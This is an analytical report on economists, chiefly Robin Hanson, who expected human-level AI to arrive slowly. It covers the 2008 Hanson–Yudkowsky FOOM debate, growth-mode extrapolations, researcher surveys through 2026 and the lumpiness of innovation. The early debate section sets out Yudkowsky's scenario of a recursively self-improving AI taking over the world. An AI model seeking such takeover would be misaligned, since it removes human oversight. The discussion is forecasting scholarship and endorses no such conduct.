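# Economists who expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, from the 2008 FOOM debate to the 2020s

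## Who expected human-level AI to take centuries

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the mental tasks people do, and about as well. Forecasts of its arrival, which researchers call timelines, range from a few years to never. Robin Hanson and a handful of other writers, most of them economists, were unusual in expecting human-level AI to transform the economy but to arrive gradually, after many decades or perhaps centuries.

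Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and then became an economist at George Mason University. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the nonprofit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argued for several weeks in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Hanson's later argument that human-level AI is far off builds on what he wrote there.

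### The debate

Yudkowsky argued that people would eventually build an AI better than themselves at designing AI. That AI would design a smarter one, which would design one smarter still, and within weeks or even hours a single AI might be able to take over the world. He called this FOOM. Hanson thought it quite unlikely. In his view, progress comes from many small innovations by many teams, so no single project gets far ahead of the rest. He expected the great upheaval to come from brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular scanned brains, detailed enough to behave as those brains would and cheap to copy.

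Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with a puzzle for investors, reprinted as the first chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He imagined a company, UberTool Corp, with a set of tools that were each useful for improving the others. It planned to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement, keep the main results to itself, and emerge only when its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

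The next day Hanson offered a real case, Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people could use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. He led a team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse he had invented, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group was going to get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a self-improving AI to do better.

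Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the difference was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. He thought this was a large part of why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with tools.

The statistician Haggstrom (2013) put rough numbers on this in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*. Writing takes up perhaps 2% of the work of research and development, so even a perfect word processor could save only about 2% of the total. The thinking inside an AI that does research might make up 90%. But if the other 10% stays as slow as before, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, and the feedback still fizzles out, though later. Yudkowsky needs the AI to speed up the remaining 10% as well,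 and Haggstrom was unsure how conclusively Yudkowsky had answered this point.

The exchange continued through December 2008, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI published the posts in 2013 as a free e-book of about 730 pages, with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case more rigorously. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. The two still disagreed, which troubled Yudkowsky in particular, because both men took seriously Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people who start from the same prior beliefs, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates, cannot go on disagreeing.

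### The outside view

They also disagreed about method. Hanson preferred to forecast from similar past cases without a detailed model of the new one, which forecasters call the outside view. Yudkowsky was much more willing to take the inside view, working out how a thing would function and deducing what it would do. Haggstrom describes this as a contrast between induction and deduction.

The UberTool post is a small specimen of the outside view. Sets of tools have improved one another throughout history, Hanson observed, and such bursts usually run out quickly. No more than three of them changed the growth rate of the world economy by much. Anyone who proposes a fourth therefore starts with long odds against him, whatever the merits of his tools. (Hanson also used the spacing of the earlier jumps to guess at the timing of the next one.)

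These economists use the same reasoning to estimate dates. They measure how far AI or automation has come and how fast it has been advancing, then calculate how long the rest would take at that rate. If much remains and progress has been slow, the estimate is many years. A promising new technique does little to shorten it, because the past rate already includes the promising new techniques of earlier decades.

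A forecaster has to choose which past cases to compare with AI. Hanson compared self-improving AI with Engelbart's laboratory and other teams of toolmakers. Yudkowsky compared it with the appearance of animal brains and human brains, and thought that even farming set too low a standard. These comparisons point in opposite directions. Haggstrom found the extrapolation from past jumps in growth "not terribly convincing", because the data set is tiny and Hanson offered little mechanism to suggest that the pattern should continue.

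Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligence and are arguing about what the new humans, who have language, might do. The observer who relies on precedent gets it badly wrong. The dialogue makes a fair point that unprecedented things happen, but it does not show that this particular one will. Haggstrom liked the chapter, but it kept reminding him of cranks who point out that people made fun of Galileo too.

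### Arrival date and takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Someone can forecast how long takeoff will last without forecasting when it will start. An argument that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, as a teenager, illustrates this. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that AIs of human ability then take over the research, running on those same computers. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point the speed in theory becomes infinite. The four years start when the AIs match human researchers, and the argument is the same whether that happens in 2010 or 2300.

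By 2008 Yudkowsky had disowned this version. He thought it naive to assume that computer speed would keep doubling indefinitely, and he expected better software to matter more than better chips. But FOOM, like the earlier version, is a claim about what happens after a starting point.

Haggstrom reports that Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought it fairly likely that computers would bring profound changes "at some point in the next 100 years or so", a range too wide to show which decade they expected. Hanson's estimates of centuries came later, from an informal survey of AI researchers. They apply to AI that people program, and he expected emulations of human brains, or "ems", to arrive sooner.

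Below are the positions of some of the people in this report. "Early" means human-level AI by about 2050, and "fast" means a takeoff of about a year or less.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland in November 2026; Yudkowsky in 2008 (date open) | Yudkowsky in 2008 (date open) |
| Slow takeoff | Rob Wiblin's slower scenario of 2026 | Hanson; Bryan Caplan, if it comes at all |

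Yudkowsky fills the whole top row because his thesis did not depend on the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. Wiblin (2026) illustrates the early and slow corner in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He finds fully automated AI research plausible by 2028 but also sees "a very real chance" of a slower takeoff that lasts until the mid-2030s. He points out that a company might replace all its researchers with AI and find that progress only doubles, because experiments still need scarce computing power.

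Hanson's view was "slow" in the sense that he denied that one system would quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. He still expected ems to change the labour market and the whole economy quickly by any ordinary standard.

The tradition is loose enough to include Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason, who doubted that superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, was plausible at all. In a 2013 Econlib post, he agreed with Hanson that it would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way if it arrived, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. He argued that very intelligent people do not seem to make themselves more intelligent, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off. Readers replied that people cannot rewrite their own brains, whereas a program might rewrite its own code, and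 that a process can level off far above human ability. Both replies seriously weaken Caplan's argument but not Hanson's, which never relied on a limit on intelligence.

So these economists had no common doctrine. Some who build growth models with AI in them, or who look for AI in the productivity statistics, share Hanson's premises but not his dates. Predictions of late arrival and slow takeoff often go together because, if AI needs thousands of small advances, it will take a long time to build and nobody will build it alone. But human-level AI could still arrive in 2030 if many people made those advances very quickly, and Hanson would then have been wrong about the date but right about the takeoff.

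### How published forecasts moved after 2020

Forecasts that human-level AI would take centuries conflicted with expert opinion well before the 2020s. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The longest series since then comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", meaning when this becomes feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 50% date as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey (first published as 2059, before the group cleaned up its data) and 2047 in the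 2023 survey. The Hungarian financial site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 2042 from the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The same surveys asked other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
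|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the right-hand column are a reason to treat those in the left with caution. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the date for occupations was 104 years later than the date for tasks in 2022, and still 56 years later in 2024. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Asking only about occupations in 2022 would have produced a date 142 years away, which is comparable to Hanson's estimates. The wording of a single question also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year in which the chance of machines doing every task reaches 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34.

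The estimates are therefore uncertain, but the change in them between surveys is harder to dismiss, because the questions stayed nearly the same and both columns moved in the same direction. Grace and colleagues widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The 2024 figures come from 1,580 respondents, a response rate of 10%, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented.

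A later survey of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) found more cautious views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply about a 40%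 chance by 2050 and even odds some years later.

Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same event, the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including the Metaculus forecasting community and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

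The AI Futures Project also publicly pushed back its forecasts. While it was writing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025 the group published a new model with central dates of May 2031 for AI that writes software almost on its own and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay to physical limits on electricity, data-centre construction and chip supply that the new model took into account.

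In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Only this last milestone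 comes close to human-level AI, since the others concern programming and AI research.

Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely. Naam's objection was broader. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume.

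The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, distinguishes between when AI will be able to do jobs and when it will be used to do them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 50% chance that AI will take at least another ten years to do half of those jobs. Employment and productivity figures, which economists rely on, reflect AI's use and may not show when AGI arrives. Alexander places the remaining 25% beyond 2045, partly, he says, to leave some room for the outside view.

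## Evidence from the long history of economic growth

Years before the UberTool post, Hanson had quantified past jumps in economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times in 2000), he described human history as a few long eras, or growth modes, in each of which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. He estimated that the next mode might begin within about a century and grow extremely fast, which is in tension with his view that AI might take several centuries.

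### The growth modes

World product is the market value of everything the world produces. Direct estimates go back only a century or two, so Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked backwards from population estimates. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so the economy grew roughly in step with population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones, partly from genetic studies, which suggested about ten thousand people two million years ago. That gave him 54 data points.

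He first added together four exponential curves, one for each mode. The average error was only 1.8%, but one curve was a puzzle. It doubled every 58 years, took over in 1730 and corresponded to nothing obvious. It seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So he tried three curves and a more flexible way of combining them:

C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes, and a determines how abruptly growth switches from one to the other. If a is 1, the formula is plain addition. The switch is sudden when a is large and very slow when a is close to zero. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry, with an average error of 1.7%. Hanson preferred this version. For comparison, he added an era before humans, in which the brains of the largest-brained animals grew.

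| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 |
| Foraging ("hunting") | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 |

The bottom row looks odd because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000, and few people would date the industrial era from 2020. In this fit, the Industrial Revolution is a very slow transition that was still under way in 2000, and 2020 is when the new mode starts to contribute more than the old one.

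### The next transition

Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones in how much faster the new mode grows and in how many times the economy doubles before it arrives.

Foragers doubled their numbers about 150 times as fast as animal brains had doubled in size. Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industry grew about 145 times as fast as farming. Hanson divides the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors to get three sample doubling times for the next economy of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

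He gave general readers a simpler version in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He put the past speed-ups at 60 to 250 times and concluded that an economy which now doubles in 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". That is too fast for his own figures, since dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The 6.3-year doubling time would give roughly a week to a month.

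The date of the next transition depends on how he counted doublings. By 2000 the economy had already doubled more times under industry than in the whole foraging or farming era, so by that count the transition was late. But if the count starts only in 2020, when industry comes to dominate, and the economy then doubles every 6.3 years for as many doublings as farming had (7.6), the transition comes in about 2067.

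| Count | If industry lasts as long as farming | As foraging | As brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All growth due to industry | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings from 2020 on | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |
| Rounded figures of 2008 | overdue | overdue | about 2075 |

The change would be abrupt. In one illustration, Hanson supposed that the new growth mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047, if it met no limits, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

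Hanson's confidence varied. In May 2000, he thought it hard to avoid concluding that the world "will likely see" such a change within a century. He wrote "could see" in the final version, in a passage that Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, and in the abstract of his December 2000 text he claimed only that the data "weakly" suggest it. In a June 1998 paper, he had used a different argument, about the supply of investment, to estimate that fast growth would start in roughly a century and a half.

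### One century or several

Most of these dates fall within about a century of when Hanson wrote. Yet according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

The two views are compatible if something other than programmed AI causes the transition. The growth figures do not identify a cause, so in the IEEE Spectrum article Hanson looked for one by elimination. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so a breakthrough in any one could not speed up the whole by much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was under 10% of US output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries is paid directly as wages. Hanson concluded that the next jump would probably come from something that replaced human labour or greatly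 improved it. He guessed that the best chance of building machines that could do this within a century was to copy the brain without first understanding the mind. Ems could then transform the economy while programmers were still far from writing a human-level AI.

This argument works only if ems arrive within about a century, and the growth record has no bearing on whether they will. Hanson expected good enough computers and brain scans within a few decades, but thought that models of every relevant type of neuron part might take longer. If ems took two centuries, either something else would have to cause the transition or the pattern would not hold.

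The estimate of several centuries assumes that research continues at roughly its present rate. But ems would presumably do AI research too, and in an economy that doubled every month they would need far fewer years to finish research that would take centuries at today's pace. So someone who accepts the growth forecast should not expect to wait several centuries for human-level AI of either kind.

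### How much a few transitions can show

Hanson extrapolated from two changes in the growth rate of world product, or three if the change from brain growth to foraging counts. Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for the timing of growth modes to follow a pattern, though he finds the extrapolation a reasonable best guess. The dates vary widely even within Hanson's paper, where the version with four added curves gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier era industry is assumed to resemble.

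In June 2008 Hanson defended this kind of forecast in a blog post, "Outside View of the Singularity", and warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception. Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He pointed out that the evidence for the outside view came from studies of things like homework. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, much as they had before, and researchers had many similar cases. The origin of animal brains and the invention of farming are not repeated instances of the same kind of event. He dismissed the contest between rival precedents, such as farming and the origin of life, as "reference class tennis". Hanson answered that he had offered many arguments besides this projection and had never tried to end the discussion with it.

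Yudkowsky is right that the homework studies lend little support to a forecast based on such dissimilar events. But his objection doesn't settle the date, and someone with no better method might still choose to rely on a weak precedent.

Hanson tested the curves himself by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the twentieth century with what happened. World product grew 37-fold. The sum of four curves gave 35-fold growth, but his preferred three-curve version gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

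The three-curve version has fit growth since 2000 poorly. It implies that the economy should be speeding up towards doubling every six years. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which also draws on De Long, lists doublings that took 20 years to 1960, 15 years to 1975 and 20 years to 1995, followed by a slower one. Doubling times are moving away from the six-year figure on which Hanson based his doubling time of about two weeks.

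The ancient data are weaker still. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets of past population and describes the method behind all of them as broadly "educated guess-work". De Long used one of the six for the years after 10,000 BC. Errors in it can shift the date considerably. If the true population at the start of an era was four times the estimate, that era had two fewer doublings, and two doublings take about 30 years at the recent pace.

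### Smooth acceleration instead of modes

Other researchers describe the same history as one continuous acceleration. They assume a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In the simplest version, the growth rate of the economy is

growth rate = s·yᴮ

where y is the size of the economy, s is a constant and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and y reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

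Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) gives an example in which B is 1. A population of 100 million in AD 1 doubles by 1000, again by 1500, again by 1750 and again by 1875. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series for self-improving computers, so the population becomes infinite by 2000. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though the exact day was mostly a joke. It fitted past data very well, but birth rates then fell around the world.

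Hanson also tried a simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes. The growth modes fit better partly because four exponential curves have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three.

The economist David Roodman built a more careful version for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He added random shocks, so that a plague or a change of climate could delay an invention by centuries, and treated actual history as one of many paths the world might have taken. Using estimates of world product back to 10,000 BC, he put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without shocks, each doubling would then take about two-thirds as long as the previous one. His median year for the explosion is 2047, and the fitted chance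 that it never comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Most of the historical observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions, but only about a fifth should fall there if the model had the right amount of randomness. History looks smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because people who guess at ancient populations tend to draw smooth lines.

Since infinite output is physically impossible, Roodman suggests that output might instead rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy might collapse after destroying something it depends on. He concedes that his curve is hard to reconcile with the United States, where output per person has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. But he thinks this steadiness is more puzzling than acceleration, because economists have a simple theory of acceleration and no equally simple theory of constant growth.

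Ben Garfinkel doubted that economic growth had undergone a long acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced the best-known population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found "very little empirical support" for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution, and thought that a one-off jump in the growth rate fitted the data at least as well. The most reliable datasets were, if anything, weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

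In a reply to Garfinkel's post, one reader agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to use but denied that this favoured separate growth modes. He argued that three exponential curves fit badly after 1500, the period with decent data. He also thought people believe in sharp revolutions largely because of the same folklore about the past that Garfinkel distrusts. I find the reader more persuasive on this narrow question, though the earlier centuries provide little usable evidence for either side. The slowdown since the 1970s is a problem for both separate modes and hyperbolic growth.

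The choice between them matters less than it might seem for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Both imply a dramatic acceleration this century, as Karnofsky points out, and neither supports a wait of several centuries.

In a third description of growth, productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, so its growth rate falls as its level rises. Philippon (2023) found this pattern in *Additive Growth* for total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reached the same conclusion with more evidence from several countries and from professional forecasts. An economist who extended this trend would expect no growth explosion. But Philippon's model also contains occasional jumps, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly increments became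 larger, and another jump would make growth faster than the trend implies.

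## Theory and data on innovation: many small advances or a few breakthroughs

Growth history doesn't show how people will build an AI, so Hanson turned to research on innovation, the branch of economics that studies where better products and methods come from. He concluded that most progress is the sum of many small improvements. If AI follows this pattern, human-level AI should arrive gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into how minds work could open an enormous gap. They disagreed about what Hanson calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones.

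### Hanson's case for small advances

In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson pictured several firms racing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed factors that would put the best firm far ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", which means that quality depends on a few crucial choices and so varies more from firm to firm. Another was how easily the firms could learn about one another's work. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, but the two still disagreed about how lumpy the design of a mind is.

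Hanson drew the same lesson from Engelbart's laboratory. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He thought a useful tool needs a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually build up among a large community of builders and users.

After the live debate of 2011, Hanson restated the issue in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) as a question of how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He used "architecture" to mean the general design of a mind, as opposed to what it knows. FOOM requires that powerful insights of this kind remain to be found, so that an AI built around one of them could find the next sooner than all the other teams together. Fast chips and editable code would not be enough, because every competing team has those.

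Hanson thought such insights were rare. Innovations with a wide scope are less common than narrow ones and usually need many small supporting innovations. Intelligence has about the widest scope possible, since it covers every mental task. Older AI researchers had also told him that new architectures were almost always rearrangements of old ones.

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he extended the argument from innovations to tools. He argued that most of what people learn at school or at work is useful for something specific, and that the few very general tools account for relatively little of the total value. If an innovation typically improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will have small effects, because most tools are small. He allowed that intelligence could be an exception if it were fundamentally simple. If a mind were made of only ten pieces, each would be big,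 and finding one would be a big event. But he saw no good reason to expect ten pieces instead of 100,000. He suspected that people who do expect so few are thinking of mathematicians like John von Neumann, and of mathematics itself, where a few elegant results seem to matter most. He may be right about some of them, but his explanation of their view isn't evidence about how many pieces a mind has.

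Hanson distinguished this from the lumpiness of tasks in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He was discussing a report by Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many separate, narrow services. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that, in deep learning, a single system trained on a whole problem had repeatedly done better than one that people had divided into parts. Hanson answered that even the best machine-learning systems had considerable structure, and that systems with a wider scope would need more. He compared the expectation of one big AI to Marx's expectation that a monopolist would end up running each industry.

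If one system can learn most tasks, AI could spread across many occupations at about the same time, even if each technical improvement was small. A single language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions, which is closer to what Shah described.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a small change producing a large gap is the human brain. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), his dialogue between two observers of the first humans, the sceptic argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with early humans, they will be 95% as good at trading ideas. The other observer suggests there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity". A slightly better brain might learn a little faster throughout childhood, and the gains might compound until it was far ahead. Or chimpanzees might lack just one essential part, without which some abilities are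 impossible. This observer admits that he does not know which explanation is right.

Hanson's explanation was that culture brings only minor benefits until a species is good enough at it, and that humans crossed this threshold while chimpanzees, which pass on some of what they learn, did not. In the AI Impacts interview, he listed the abilities humans would have needed to cross it: watching someone, mapping that person's movements onto their own, controlling their hands finely and making more distinct sounds. These look like modest improvements to abilities that chimpanzees already have. Hanson added that human and chimpanzee brains look much the same in fine detail, though he said he was relying on other people's research.

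He may well be right about the brain, but his explanation also supports much of Yudkowsky's argument. If a few modest improvements carried one species past a threshold and let it dominate the others, then small advances can have a sudden, very large effect. Likewise, an AI that is slightly too unreliable to do research alone might be of limited use until a small improvement lets it do the work of a whole laboratory.

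Hanson also questioned whether the leader would stay ahead. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he pointed out that useful genes cannot cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way to copy what humans had. Ideas do pass between people, which limits how much the first person to have an idea can gain from it. He asked what barriers would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky correctly replied that a human could not simply install a better algorithm for the cortex, but rival AIs might be able to install better algorithms. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others. When a reader objected that the comparison with brains was a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed and said that the debate would have been over if the comparison had proved anything.

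Hanson said in 2019 that he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

### The waiting time for one breakthrough or a hundred

In the same interview, Hanson explained how lumpiness affects a forecast. Suppose that human-level AI needs one more breakthrough, that it is equally likely to come in any year, and that the average wait is 200 years. There is then a 1 in 200 chance that it comes next year. The chance that it comes within t years is

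1 − e^(−t/200)

which is 9.5% for a period of 20 years. Hanson thought that even half a percent a year would be high enough to justify doing something about it now.

Now suppose that human-level AI needs a hundred steps, one after another, and that each takes two years on average. The average total is still 200 years, but quick and slow steps largely cancel out. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, to 200/√100, or 20 years. Researchers would finish within 20 years only if, by luck alone, they took the hundred steps at ten times the expected speed.

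| Steps needed, in sequence | Average time per step | Spread around 200 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 200 years | 9.5% | 39% |
| 10 | 20 years | 63 years | about 1 in 9 million | 3% |
| 100 | 2 years | 20 years | practically zero | about 1 in 3 billion |

Hanson said that progress without big lumps might take 10% more or less time than expected, which is also what a hundred equal steps would give. Even ten steps are enough to rule out an early surprise for most purposes.

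But every row of the table assumes an average of 200 years, which doesn't depend on lumpiness. Hanson took his long dates from other sources, mainly extrapolations of researchers' past rate of progress. If the hundred steps took two months each, the average total would be under 17 years, and the chance of finishing within 20 years would be about 97%. It also matters whether the steps must be done in sequence. If a hundred teams each took one step and all started at once, the last team would finish after about ten years on average, even if each step took an average of two years.

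The narrow spread is also misleading if nobody knows how long a step takes. A forecaster might be 90% sure that the steps take two years each, but see a 10% chance that they take two months. She would then put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 9.7%, almost exactly the same as for a single random breakthrough. Small steps make the date predictable only if the forecaster already has a good idea of how many remain and how fast people are taking them.

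Hanson partly accepted this. He said that anyone with no idea how close the goal is would still get a more or less random date. But he replied that experienced AI researchers do have a rough idea, and that they largely agreed it was not close. The late date therefore rests on their judgement of the distance rather than on the theory of innovation.

Yudkowsky's side has the same gap. A commenter on his post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) wrote that anyone relying on future insights has to ask how often they occur and how many AI would need, and did not find the record encouraging. Even if AI needs only one more breakthrough, it could be centuries away.

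### Measurements of lumpiness

Hanson prefers to measure advances by citations. If researchers divide each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most disciplines. A few papers are cited a great many times, but in Hanson's account they still receive a relatively small share of all citations. The pattern holds even in mathematics, where people like to think that a handful of theorems matter most. Hanson expected recent machine learning to show the same pattern.

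However, citations may be a poor measure of the size of an advance. The best paper of the year may collect the most citations whether it improved performance by 1% or a hundredfold. If citations depend on a paper's rank within its field, every field will produce a similar citation curve, however lumpy its progress. Hanson himself raised this possibility and thought it unlikely, but it would explain why the curves are so similar across fields.

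Measurements of performance avoid this problem. Hanson recalled a data series on the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive from about 1800 onwards, and he found it fairly smooth. For software, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), published by Yudkowsky's own institute, collected records from areas where programs have a clear score. Strength in chess is measured in Elo points, and strength in Go is measured in stones, the head start that a weaker player needs.

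| Area | Typical progress | Part played by better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5 to 15% a year in competitions | None, as the hardware was fixed |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | Roughly half |
| Go | About one stone a year over three decades | Roughly half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year over two decades | Unclear |
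| Physics simulations | Varied | Roughly half |
| Some optimisation problems | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, as the tests used the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Grace concluded that improvements tend to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Across these tasks, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. These findings are good evidence for Hanson's view, with some reservations. The smooth averages in the logic competitions hid very uneven gains on particular problems. Grace also warned that people tend to report on areas where progress has been fast, and that a quality with an agreed score may improve faster than the vaguer qualities people care about.

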